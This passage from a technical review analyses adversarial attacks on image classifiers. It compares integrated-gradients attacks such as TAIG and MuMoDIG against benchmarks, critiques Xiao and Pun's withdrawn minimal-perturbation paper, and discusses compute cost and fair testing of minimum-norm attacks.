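Better baselines added less than six percentage points to MIG's result. Transforming the images added another five, and removing the non-monotonic paths added twelve more. Another test varied one setting at a time and measured the attack's success rate on seven networks. With one path point, one baseline and one transformation, the rate was 59.2%. Fifty path points raised it to 67.9%, fifty baselines to 75.0% and fifty transformations to 82.8%. Ren and colleagues explain that neighbouring points on a path have very similar gradients, so more points add little information.

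In its standard setting, MuMoDIG uses a single point per path, 65% of the way from the baseline to the transformed image. One gradient approximates an integral poorly, so the result largely lacks the completeness that defines integrated gradients. It is mostly an average of gradients over transformed and darkened images, with each pixel weighted by its distance from the baseline.

There are two reasons to doubt that the path must be monotonic. First, the reversed signs come from the factor xᵢ − bᵢ, so an attacker can avoid them by leaving it out. Ren and colleagues' proof concerns only this factor, and their table has no version without it. Second, TAIG-R transfers much better than TAIG-S, even though at τ = 0.03 the noise makes about a quarter of its segments run downwards for a mid-grey pixel. This second objection assumes that the attack multiplies each gradient by the change along its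 own segment, as Huang and Kong's formula requires. An implementation that multiplies the average gradient by the whole distance from black would not have these reversals.

Ren and colleagues point out that an explanation depends on the size of the product of slope and distance, while an attack depends mainly on the sign of the slope. They therefore warn against simply adopting improved attribution methods for attacks. IDGI, for example, removes noise from explanations, but its path need not be monotonic.

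### The 2026 transfer benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared about a hundred transfer attacks. For most untargeted attacks, they built the perturbations on ResNet-50 from 1,000 images, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. They tested them on the surrogate itself, seven other networks and five defences. The average below includes the surrogate:

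| Attack | Success on surrogate | Average |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 27.7% |
| TAIG | 99.8% | 34.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 38.3% |
| LinBP | 100.0% | 46.6% |
| SIM | 100.0% | 47.9% |
| MIG | 100.0% | 47.9% |
| MuMoDIG | 98.6% | 65.2% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 91.2% |

The printed average for TAIG is 31.1%, but the 13 results in its row average 34.5%. The benchmark does not specify whether this is TAIG-S or TAIG-R. Either way, TAIG scores below plain momentum and far below LinBP, although TAIG-R, the random-path version, beat LinBP in Huang and Kong's tests.

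SIM is the scaled-copy attack that Huang and Kong call SI, with momentum added. Its results differ from MIG's by at most 1.2 percentage points on each of the 13 networks and defences. One would expect this if integrated gradients from a black baseline act as an average over darkened copies. It also suggests that the attributions contribute nothing to transfer beyond this averaging.

MuMoDIG ranks sixth among the 27 gradient-based attacks and MIG thirteenth. MEF, which ranks first in that group, searches for perturbations around which the loss stays high in every direction. OPS has the highest average of all the attacks. It combines many transformations of the image with random noise, so it also averages gradients over altered images, but these images don't lie on a path from a baseline.

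How the strongest attacks rank depends on the test. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, Ren and colleagues reported 73.9% for MuMoDIG and 67.2% for SIA, an attack that transforms separate blocks of the image. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, SIA reached 71.1% and MuMoDIG 65.2%. Ren and colleagues allowed every attack six extra images per step, while Wang and colleagues set the parameters separately for each attack. This difference may explain part of the reversal.

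### Why better transfer can mean a larger perturbation

The shortest path across one network's decision boundary may depend on slopes that other networks don't share. Suppose the surrogate and the target both have a margin of 2, but the margin's gradient is (3, 4) in the surrogate and (3, −1) in the target. The two gradients are equal for the first input but have opposite signs for the second.

| Direction | L2 distance to fool the surrogate | L2 distance to fool the target |
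|---|---|---|
| Against the surrogate's gradient | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Lower the first input only | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A transfer attack should lower only the first input, because this fools both networks at a third of the distance needed when following the surrogate's gradient. If the attacker only wants to fool the surrogate, lowering only the first input makes the perturbation 67% larger. Averaging over altered images may suppress slopes peculiar to the surrogate, but a minimum-norm attack needs those slopes when they are steep. Huang and Kong acknowledge the difference in a footnote. They do not aim for close agreement with the gradient, because it would only show that the attack is stronger in the white-box setting.

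Their targeted attacks offer some evidence, since a chosen wrong label is hard enough to reach that not every attack succeeds on the surrogate. They put integrated gradients into LinBP, into the momentum attack with diverse inputs (DI), and into ILA, which refines an existing adversarial example by increasing its effect on a hidden layer. These are the results at size 0.03, with average transfer to the five other networks in brackets:

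| Attack | Plain gradient | TAIG-S | TAIG-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinBP | 98.68% (0.40%) | 67.40% (1.53%) | 62.54% (2.93%) |
| DI with momentum | 99.84% (0.06%) | 98.22% (0.58%) | 97.66% (2.25%) |
| ILA | 58.86% (0.25%) | 63.34% (1.07%) | 69.40% (1.54%) |

Integrated gradients improved transfer for LinBP and DI but reduced their success on the surrogate, and the effect on LinBP was large. ILA improved on both measures. It uses the attributions only to produce the example it then refines, not to set the direction of its later steps.

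DeCoWA, an attack that warps the image before computing the gradient, is a more extreme case in the benchmark. It fooled VGG-16 on 98.7% of images but its own surrogate on only 92.6%. I-FGSM fooled the same surrogate on 99.6%, although it transferred worse than any other gradient-based attack. OPS is an exception, since it transferred best and still fooled the surrogate on 99.8% of images. However, at a budget of 16/255, an attack can take a very inefficient route and still succeed.

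MIG also failed on some images when it attacked its own surrogate. *Supplementary Material for Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers* (Ma, Li et al., 2023) reports that it fooled six of eight undefended networks on more than 99% of images, but ConvNeXt on only 91.92% and Swin on 93.02%. The supplement has no white-box results for the plain gradient on those two networks, so the failures may not be due to integrated gradients.

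Transfer attacks are also not designed to stop at the boundary. At a budget of 8/255, Huang and Kong measured a root-mean-square change of 0.023 for TAIG-S, slightly less than for the five attacks they compared it with. TAIG-S also left about 8% of the values unchanged, compared with 2% to 5% for the others, probably in part because exactly black pixels get zero attribution. For a 224 × 224 colour image, a root-mean-square change of 0.023 is an L2 norm of about 8.9, roughly 16 times the average distance at which Wang, Fredrikson and Datta found the boundary of an ordinary ResNet-50.

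## The attack called integrated adaptive gradients

The attacks that follow integrated gradients at each step were built to transfer between models, not to find small perturbations. Xiao and Pun (2019) aimed for the smallest perturbation in *Generating Minimal Adversarial Perturbations with Integrated Adaptive Gradients*, but their attack does not use integrated gradients. "Integrated" in the title means "combined", and each step of the attack is a weighted sum of three updates borrowed from methods for training neural networks. The paper appeared in April 2019, and Xiao and Pun withdrew it in May.

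The names get confused because Xiao and Pun cite Sundararajan and colleagues and describe integrated gradients as a way to find the best direction for an update. But their algorithm has no baseline or path, so completeness does not apply to it. Each step needs only one gradient, as in I-FGSM.

### Adaptive step sizes

An ordinary gradient step multiplies every slope by the same number, so an input with a slope of 4 moves 400 times as far as an input with a slope of 0.01. Adaptive methods, which are standard in network training, divide each input's slope by the typical size of its past slopes:

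stepᵢ = α · gᵢ / √vᵢ

Here gᵢ is the current slope and vᵢ is an average of the squares of the slopes so far. AdaGrad weights all past slopes equally, while RMSProp favours recent ones by means of a running average:

vᵢ ← τ · vᵢ + (1 − τ) · gᵢ²

A third method, Adadelta, also multiplies the result by the typical size of the input's earlier steps, which removes the need to choose α. All three usually add a tiny constant δ to avoid dividing by zero.

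Suppose one input has a slope of 4 at the first step and 1 at the second, while another has a slope of 0.01 at both. For the first input, the average of the squared slopes is 8.5, and its square root is 2.92, so the second step is 1/2.92 = 0.34 times α. For the second input, the second step is 0.01/0.01 = 1 times α. The second input moves about three times as far despite its much smaller slope, because its slope has not fallen.

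If v contains only the current slope, the step is g/√(g²), which is the sign of g. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* uses this identity to show that the sign step of I-FGSM and PGD is an adaptive step without memory. Adding memory turns PGD into AdaGrad and allows a single step to be larger than α, so the attack has to project the result back into the budget.

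The paper tested the effect of the memory on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate, a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. It measured visibility by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of the original and altered images in a network's feature space. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. The transfer rates below are averages over the seven other networks in its main comparison:

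| Attack | Success on surrogate | Average transfer | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 13.9% | 11.7 |
| PGD | 98.7% | 13.0% | 13.0 |
| AdaGrad | 99.8% | 14.8% | 13.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 27.0% | 30.3 |
| AdaMI (adaptive MI-FGSM) | 100.0% | 28.9% | 34.6 |

Adaptive steps improved transfer by one or two percentage points, but made the perturbations slightly more visible. The paper describes AdaGrad's perturbations as less perceptible than PGD's, although they are more perceptible by its FID figures. FID doesn't measure a perturbation's norm, and all these attacks had the same budget, so the experiment can't show which attack needs the smallest perturbation. But it gives no reason to expect adaptive steps to make perturbations smaller.

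### Three updates in one step

Xiao and Pun compute each perturbation as

r = ε · (0.1·u₁ + 0.1·u₂ + 0.8·u₃)

where ε is the perturbation size. The labels in their algorithm suggest that u₁, u₂ and u₃ stand for AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adadelta. They say that they chose the weights by trying different values at L-infinity sizes of 1, 10 and 100, but they give no results for the other weights.

The printed formulas differ from the usual ones. In this table, avg is a running average over the steps, and the tiny constants are left out:

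| Update | Usual formula | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | g / √avg(g²) | g / √avg(g) |
| u₂, in the version of RMSProp that subtracts the mean | g / √(avg(g²) − avg(g)²) | g / √(avg(g) − avg(g²)) |
| u₃ | g · √avg(u₃²) / √avg(g²) | sign(g · √avg(u₃) / √avg(g)) |

The first update takes the square root of an average of slopes rather than an average of squared slopes. This average is negative wherever the slopes have been mostly negative, and a negative number has no real square root. The other two updates have the same fault. On the first step, it affects every input with a negative slope, typically about half of them. A program would return an error or "not a number" for these inputs, so Xiao and Pun must have run something other than the printed algorithm.

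Even where the roots exist, the first two printed updates have almost no effect. If a slope is 0.0001 and τ is 0.9, u₁ is about 0.03 on the first step. Its weight is 0.1, so it adds 0.003 to the sum, while the sign in u₃ adds 0.8. The attack is then practically I-FGSM with a step 20% shorter.

The usual formulas would give the first two updates more influence. With τ at 0.9, these updates are 3.16 and 3.33 times the slope's sign on the first step, and the weighted sum is 1.45. The perturbation would then exceed ε by 45%. The algorithm has no clipping step, even though it specifies a result within ε.

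A correct version would also never reverse the direction of an input's step, because each update multiplies the slope by a positive factor and the sum keeps the sign of the current slope. Gradients from earlier steps affect only how far an input moves. In this respect the attack is closer to I-FGSM than MI-FGSM or TAIG is, since MI-FGSM's running total and TAIG's path average can have the opposite sign to the current slope. Xiao and Pun argue that adaptive updates help the attack escape local minima. Uneven step lengths can lead it to a different point after several steps, but nothing in the formula favours a closer one.

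The attack repeats its steps until the network no longer returns the original label. The printed loop has another gap, because it neither updates the image between rounds nor adds the new perturbation to the old one. If the first step doesn't change the label, the next round computes essentially the same step, and the loop never ends. Presumably the actual program updated the image each round, as I-FGSM does.

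### The reported results

Xiao and Pun used 3,000 ImageNet validation images, three from each class, and ten iterations. They compared their attack with I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on six networks. These are the white-box success rates at an L-infinity size of 10, on the scale from 0 to 255:

| Network | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Integrated adaptive gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 98.41% | 99.69% | 99.95% |
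| Inception v4 | 96.72% | 95.27% | 97.04% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 96.65% | 97.01% | 97.14% |
| VGG16 | 94.83% | 94.22% | 96.70% |
| VGG19 | 92.62% | 95.17% | 96.67% |
| ResNet152 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

The new attack had the highest rate on five networks and tied on the sixth, mostly by small margins. On Inception v3, it beat MI-FGSM by about eight images in 3,000. It also transferred best in 8 of 12 pairs of networks, averaging 35.7%, against 34.7% for I-FGSM and 33.6% for MI-FGSM. All three did poorly in targeted attacks, where the wrong label had to be "crane". At size 10, they reached the target on 36% to 43% of images, and the new attack led MI-FGSM by at most about one percentage point.

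The case for small perturbations rests on a different test, in which the attacks had to fool an ensemble. Xiao and Pun averaged the logits of three networks and attacked the result. They measured the mean absolute change, which is the L1 norm divided by the number of values. Here are the means for images of 299 × 299 pixels, with success rates in brackets:

| Limit | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Integrated adaptive gradients |
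|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 1 | 0.004 (13.50%) | 0.007 (16.16%) | 0.005 (14.92%) |
| L-infinity, 5 | 0.021 (23.42%) | 0.026 (28.88%) | 0.015 (26.96%) |
| L-infinity, 10 | 0.040 (35.74%) | 0.049 (41.09%) | 0.028 (42.31%) |
| L2, 300 | 0.002 (60.76%) | 0.003 (67.31%) | 0.003 (65.18%) |
| L2, 900 | 0.007 (77.98%) | 0.008 (78.25%) | 0.007 (74.26%) |
| L2, 1500 | 0.013 (83.78%) | 0.014 (84.18%) | 0.012 (86.34%) |

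At an L-infinity size of 10, the new attack's mean change is 30% below that of I-FGSM and 43% below that of MI-FGSM, and its success rate is the highest of the three. At size 1, I-FGSM makes a smaller change than the new attack. Under the L2 limits, the mean changes differ by only 0.001 or 0.002, and the new attack has the lowest success rate at a limit of 900. The results for images of 224 × 224 pixels are similar, with a clear advantage for the new attack at L-infinity sizes of 5 and 10 and almost none under L2.

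Xiao and Pun do not give the scale of these means. It cannot run from 0 to 1, because MI-FGSM's mean of 0.049 would then exceed the limit of 10 levels, which would be 0.039. A scale from −1 to 1, on which 10 levels are 0.078, would fit all the figures. They also do not say whether the means include failed attacks, which matters a great deal at size 10, where more than half the attacks on this ensemble failed.

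### The claim of minimality

Xiao and Pun conclude that the distance their attack covers is close to the minimum distance to the decision boundary. They support this with a derivation that starts from an optimal gradient, the one that leads to the boundary by the shortest route. They write each of the gradients they combine as the optimal gradient times a factor 1 + γᵢ. With weights αᵢ that add up to 1, the sum is then

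combined gradient = optimal gradient × (1 + Σ αᵢγᵢ)

and it approaches the optimal gradient as the γᵢ approach zero.

The derivation assumes what it should prove. If each γᵢ is a single number greater than −1, every gradient in the sum already points in the optimal direction, so there is no reason to combine them. If γᵢ can differ from one input to the next, almost any gradient fits the equation, including a useless one. The derivation also doesn't show that the γᵢ are small for AdaGrad, RMSProp or Adadelta.

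Averaging several directions can help when their errors cancel. For example, two directions 30° to either side of the best one average to the best direction. But all three updates here start from the same gradient at the same image, so they share its errors. Where the slope has the wrong sign for the full distance to the boundary, all three move the input the wrong way.

The ensemble results also contradict the claim. Under the L-infinity limit of 10, the new attack changed the values by 0.028 on average and succeeded on 42.31% of images. Under the L2 limit of 300, plain I-FGSM changed them by only 0.002 and succeeded on 60.76%. By Xiao and Pun's chosen measure, the new attack's perturbations were 14 times as large, yet it succeeded less often. An L2 attack may concentrate its changes on fewer inputs, so the L-infinity perturbations could still be small in their own norm. Xiao and Pun did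 not measure the smallest L-infinity perturbation that flips each image's label, which they would have needed to show this.

They also did not compare their attack with any minimum-norm attack, though they cite DeepFool and describe the Carlini–Wagner attack, both years old by then. They compared it only with two fixed-budget attacks, which do not look for the smallest change.

Even the advantage over I-FGSM and MI-FGSM may come entirely from when the attacks stop, rather than from the three updates. If all attacks take ten equal steps and the label flips at the third, an attack that stops there uses 30% of the budget, while one that continues can use all of it. Xiao and Pun stop their algorithm at the first change of label, but do not say whether they did the same for I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) describes an I-FGSM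 that stops as soon as it misleads the classifier, while *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* defines it with a fixed number of steps.

It is unclear from the figures which convention the baselines followed. If only the new attack stopped early, its changes should be only slightly smaller where most attacks fail, and at size 1 on the larger images they were indeed no smaller. But early stopping should also have reduced the changes under the L2 limits, where most attacks succeeded, yet the means were nearly equal. The shorter sign step could also explain the difference, since a factor of 0.8 would reduce the changes under an L-infinity limit, but not under L2 if the attack rescales each step to a set length. MI-FGSM's poor transfer also suggests that the baselines were unusual, since it normally transfers much better than I-FGSM.

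### The earlier and later papers

Xiao and Pun wrote about gradient-based attacks before and after the withdrawn paper. *Adaptive Gradient for Adversarial Perturbations Generation* (Xiao and Pun, 2019) covered adaptive gradients two months earlier. *Adversarial example generation with adaptive gradient search for single and ensemble deep neural network* (Xiao, Pun and Liu, 2020) covered adaptive gradients and ensembles, the two main subjects of the withdrawn paper. It is the most likely successor, but its title omits the words "integrated" and "minimal", and the shared subjects do not establish that its attack uses the same weighted sum. *Improving adversarial attacks on deep neural networks via constricted gradient-based perturbations* (Xiao and Pun, 2021) covered constricting the perturbations. The 2020 and 2021 papers appeared in *Information Sciences*.

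## Cost and fair comparison with gradient-sign and iterative attacks

Unlike Xiao and Pun's attack, an attack that really uses integrated gradients must compute a separate gradient at every point on the path. If it computes thirty times as many gradients as the attack it is compared with and finds smaller perturbations, the extra computation may explain the difference.

### Counting gradients

Each gradient takes a forward pass through the network to compute the scores and a backward pass to compute the slopes. How much computation integrated gradients add depends on how often the attack computes them. IFPA and IUA rank the inputs once, so they need only one path. A path with 30 points takes 30 gradients, compared with one for a ranking by the plain gradient. If the optimiser then takes 1,000 steps, the ranking adds only 3% to the computation.

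Recomputing the attributions at every step is much more expensive. Huang and Kong used 30 points per path in TAIG and gave larger perturbations more steps:

| Perturbation size | Steps | Gradients for I-FGSM | Gradients for TAIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 20 | 20 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 50 | 1,500 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 3,000 |

The 30 gradients in one step do not depend on each other, so a graphics card with enough memory can compute them in parallel, and the running time may grow by less than a factor of 30. But the same card could run PGD from 30 starting points in parallel, so parallel computation does not give integrated gradients an advantage over PGD.

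AttackBench's limit of 2,000 passes allows 1,000 gradients, since each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. FMN could therefore take about 1,000 steps, while an attack that computes gradients at 30 path points per step could take only 33.

Some of the points at which TAIG-R computes gradients may be unnecessary. In a test at 8/255, Huang and Kong raised the number of segments in its random path from 20 to 200, with one gradient per segment. Average transfer rose from 53.02% to 56.88% with ten times the computation, and 50 segments gave most of that gain. Extra segments also helped more than extra points on each segment. With 100 gradients per step, 100 segments gave 56.86%, while 20 segments with five points each gave 55.36%. They did not try fewer than 20 points, so a version that uses less computation might transfer nearly as well.

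### TAIG at equal cost

In Huang and Kong's main test, TAIG computed six times as many gradients as SI, which averages over only five copies of the image per step. In an appendix, they let SI and LinBP compute as many gradients as TAIG. These are the average success rates on the five target networks:

| Size | Gradients | SI | LinBP | TAIG-S | TAIG-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 600 | 27.76% | 46.45% | 31.72% | 52.82% |
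| 0.05 | 1,500 | 46.69% | 75.41% | 52.13% | 79.83% |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 75.74% | 96.80% | 77.15% | 96.90% |

The extra gradients improved LinBP slightly, but they improved SI by almost nine percentage points at size 0.1. Huang and Kong describe both improvements as slight. At that size, TAIG-S's lead over SI fell from 10.2 points to 1.4. At the two smaller sizes, TAIG-S still led SI by 4 to 5 points.

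TAIG-R's lead over LinBP shrinks from 6.4 points at perturbation size 0.03 to 0.1 points at size 0.1. LinBP also needs much less computation. In the main test, it reached 96.42% at size 0.1 with 300 gradients, while TAIG-R needed 3,000 to reach 96.90%.

The near tie is specific to attacks that use ResNet50 as the surrogate. On VGG19, Huang and Kong tried all 16 layers at which LinBP could start treating ReLUs as linear, then ran the best two versions with 3,000 gradients each. At 16/255, these averaged 75.36% and 70.69% on six target networks, compared with 90.27% for TAIG-R.

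NI-VT is a momentum attack that corrects each gradient with gradients from nearby images. When it computed as many gradients as TAIG-R, it averaged 30.31%, 48.36% and 77.48% at the three sizes, well below TAIG-R but close to TAIG-S. So the random path keeps its advantage in transfer when every attack computes the same number of gradients. The straight path, which gives integrated gradients in their original form, does about as well as other ways of averaging gradients and trails LinBP by 15 to 23 points.

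These tests do not include plain I-FGSM with 600 to 3,000 steps or with 30 restarts. They also measure only transfer, so they do not show which attack needs the smallest white-box perturbation, and neither does the main test.

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) gave more computation to two attacks that don't use attributions, and both succeeded more often. On 700 ImageNet photographs, the success rate of APGD-L1, the version of APGD for L1 budgets, was 88.71% with one run and 92.43% with five. Raising FMN from 100 to 500 steps on CIFAR-10 increased its success rate only from 95.96% to 96.40%. An attack that uses thirty times as much computation because of integrated gradients should be compared with ordinary attacks given the same increase.

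### A fair test of minimality

A fair comparison runs every attack on the same network and the same correctly classified images. All attacks stay within the same legal range of pixel values, and their perturbations are measured in the same norm and units. If one attack uses bisection or a stage that removes unnecessary pixels from the perturbation, the others do too.

The limit on computation should cover everything an attack does, including computing attributions. Scionis and colleagues count forward and backward passes, which is fairer than counting steps. Comparing attacks at several limits also helps, because some need more passes to become effective. Scionis and colleagues' combination of L1 attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of 13 networks with 4,000 passes, and on all 13 with 12,000.

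The average perturbation size can hide important differences between attacks. Suppose attack A finds perturbations of sizes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for three images, and attack B finds 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. B has the smaller average, 0.33 compared with 0.40, but A fools two images at a limit of 0.2, where B fools none. At a limit of 0.4, B fools all three images and A fools two. A curve of success rate against perturbation size shows these differences.

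A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in a single run, because an image counts as fooled at every limit above the size of the perturbation found for it. A fixed-budget attack has to run again at each limit. Ranking defences at a single limit can mislead. When Scionis and colleagues moved the limit away from its usual value, 17 CIFAR-10 networks shifted by at least five places in the L2 ranking. Rankings of attacks can change in the same way.

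The baselines should include the strongest minimum-norm attacks for the norm in question, such as σ-zero for L0 and DDN for L2, which led the tests by Cinà and colleagues. They also need good settings. *HO-FMN* reports that adjusting FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule produced smaller perturbations on 12 networks trained to resist attack. An attack with integrated gradients could therefore beat a badly tuned FMN even if its attributions contributed nothing. Researchers should tune all the attacks equally carefully, on images kept out of the final comparison.

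Even a clear win over good baselines would not show that integrated gradients caused it, since the attack may also have a better optimiser. To find out, researchers can keep the attack fixed and replace only the attributions:

| Replacement | What it would mean if integrated gradients did better |
|---|---|
| Random order | The attributions contain useful information about which pixels to change |
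| Reversed order | The attack benefits from changing high-ranked pixels, not just from favouring some pixels over others |
| Plain gradient at the input | The path adds something to the local slope |
| Average gradient over 30 noisy copies of the input | The path from the baseline helps more than ordinary averaging does |

Random and reversed orders make sense only for choosing pixels. The plain gradient and the noisy average can also replace integrated gradients as the step direction.

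Researchers should also compare the attacks image by image. On a network small enough for Reluplex, they could measure how much larger each attack's perturbations are than the exact minimum.

None of the integrated-gradients attacks described above has been tested this way. Hsieh and colleagues came closest when they gave PGD different rankings of the inputs, and integrated gradients did no better than the plain gradient.

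### Steering a shared budget

Two preprints of October 2026 provide the closest recent evidence on how an attack should distribute its changes, though neither uses integrated gradients. One of them, *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026), tests whether an importance map can help an attack allocate an L1 budget. The budget limited the average change per colour value to 4/255, and a separate cap limited the change to each value to about 12/255.

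Their map uses the plain gradient. For each pixel, they average the absolute slopes of the true class's logit over the three colours, at the clean image. They limit extreme values and rescale the map so that its mean is 1. The attack then maximises the usual loss plus λ times a reward:

reward = Σᵢ (Mᵢ − 1) · |rᵢ| / (n · b)

Here Mᵢ is the importance of input i, rᵢ is its change, n is the number of inputs and b is the average change allowed. If one input has an importance of 1.8 and another 0.2, moving a change of 0.01 from the second to the first raises the sum by 0.016. The attack can still change unimportant pixels if this increases the loss enough, whereas the masks in IFPA and IUA prevent such changes.

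Shirian and Vadaei tested ten combinations of a data set and a network trained to resist attack. The baselines were PMA, which attacks the margin between probabilities, and APGD with two losses. All the attacks had the same budget and caps. The guided attack beat the best baseline in every case, by 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points. It put 19% to 30% of its total change into the most important tenth of the pixels, while the baselines put about 11% there.

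They then replaced the map and kept the rest of the attack fixed, which is the kind of control that the papers on IFPA and IUA lack. These are the success rates on one network per data set:

| Importance map | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Random | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Reversed | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Smoothed gradient | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% |
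| Gradient | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

A random map, used as a control, produced 31% to 43% of the full gain, so much of the benefit came from distributing the changes unevenly, regardless of which pixels changed most. The gradient map added a further 5 to 10 points, so the choice of pixels also matters.

The appendices contain no map made with integrated gradients, and Shirian and Vadaei do not claim that the clean gradient is the best guide. Their map takes one gradient, and the success rates stayed the same when they dropped one of the 50 attack steps to offset this. A map from 30 path points would leave only 20 steps under the same limit. It might also differ little from the gradient map on these networks, because training against attacks tends to make gradients smoother. An ordinary network would be a better place to look for a difference.

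The gains also look smaller next to a specialised L1 attack. In a separate comparison on three of the networks, Shirian and Vadaei adapted APGD-L1 to the same budget and caps. It succeeded on 32.55%, 49.19% and 69.00% of images, compared with 17.98%, 32.53% and 36.00% for the guided attack. APGD-L1 already concentrates its changes on influential inputs, so the importance map may supply part of what the weaker baselines lacked. Shirian and Vadaei did not report a test that added the map to APGD-L1, which would show whether it contributes anything more.

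The results without caps show that the guided attack does not find minimal perturbations. On a CIFAR-10 network, APGD-L1 fooled 84.03% of images with a total change of at most 12. The guided attack fooled only 18.01%, though it was allowed a total change of about 48. So for at least 66% of the images, the guided attack missed a successful perturbation that needed no more than a quarter of its budget.

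### Capping the largest changes

In the other preprint, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat asked how much L1 attacks depend on making large changes to a few values. They limited how much three attacks (APGD-L1, FMN and SLIDE) could change each colour value, while keeping the total L1 budget at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet. They tested each attack on six ordinary networks, giving 18 combinations.

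For each combination, they looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its original success. The median attack kept 97%, which is not surprising because they selected the caps to keep at least 95%. The tightness of the caps is more informative. All 18 were between 2/255 and 32/255, and the median largest change fell by 80%.

To measure how widely an attack spreads its changes, Shirian and colleagues use the effective number of changed values:

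(‖r‖₁ / ‖r‖₂)²

The effective number is 1 for a single change of 0.4 and 4 for four changes of 0.1, although both have an L1 norm of 0.4. The typical effective number nearly tripled with the caps, but not because the attacks used less of their budget. When Shirian and colleagues reran APGD-L1 without a cap at the same L1 norm, the median effective number was 37 on CIFAR-10, compared with 90 under the cap, and 215 on ImageNet, compared with 1,770. Perturbations with the same L1 norm can therefore change very different numbers of values, so a low L0 count is not evidence of a small L1 norm.

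Some attacks even succeeded more often with a cap. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer for ImageNet, APGD-L1's success rate rose from 63.50% without a cap to 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have failed to find a successful perturbation within its budget on at least 15% of images. A restriction can evidently make the search easier. Limiting an attack to the pixels with the highest attributions could help for the same reason, even if a random set of pixels would have worked as well.

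Results varied more on networks trained to resist attack. On two networks trained against L-infinity attacks, APGD-L1 could not keep 95% of its success under any of the caps, while SLIDE could with a cap of 64/255 on one network and 4/255 on the other. How much large changes matter therefore depends on both the network and the attack.

The point at which an attack applies the cap also affects its success rate. Shirian and colleagues compared a search that respected a cap of 16/255 at every step with one that ignored the cap and clipped the finished perturbation. On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, clipping afterwards gave success rates of 46.72% for APGD-L1 and 3.83% for FMN. Enforcing the cap during the search raised these rates by 45 and 88 percentage points, respectively. FMN probably lost more from clipping because it stops very close to the decision boundary, where removing a small part of the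 perturbation restores the correct label.

### Fixing the pixels in advance

An attacker might run an ordinary attack on the whole image, then keep only the changes to pixels with high attributions. The clipping experiment suggests that this would often fail, because the attack cannot make up for the discarded changes. IFPA and IUA avoid this problem by applying their mask at every step. However, the capped attacks kept most of their success by shifting change to other pixels, and IFPA and IUA cannot shift change to pixels outside the mask.

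A cap makes this limitation more serious. If an attack may change k values by at most c each, its total change cannot exceed k·c. On a scale from 0 to 1, IUA changed about 83 MNIST pixels by an average of 0.48, a total of about 40. With a cap of 32/255, the total change to those 83 pixels could be at most about 10. IUA would have to change about 320 pixels, or two-fifths of the image, to reach the original total.

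Without a cap, a small fixed set can still be useful if the attacker cares only about L0. Even then, the attack should be able to revise the set, as σ-zero does. It could also use the attributions as a preference that the loss can override, as Shirian and Vadaei's reward suggests. Too strong a preference can hurt the attack. On CIFAR-10, their success rate peaked at 20.6% with λ at 0.35 and fell to 14.7% with λ at 1, even as the attack concentrated more of its change in the most important pixels. A fixed mask is stricter still, since it excludes pixels no matter how much changing them would increase the loss.
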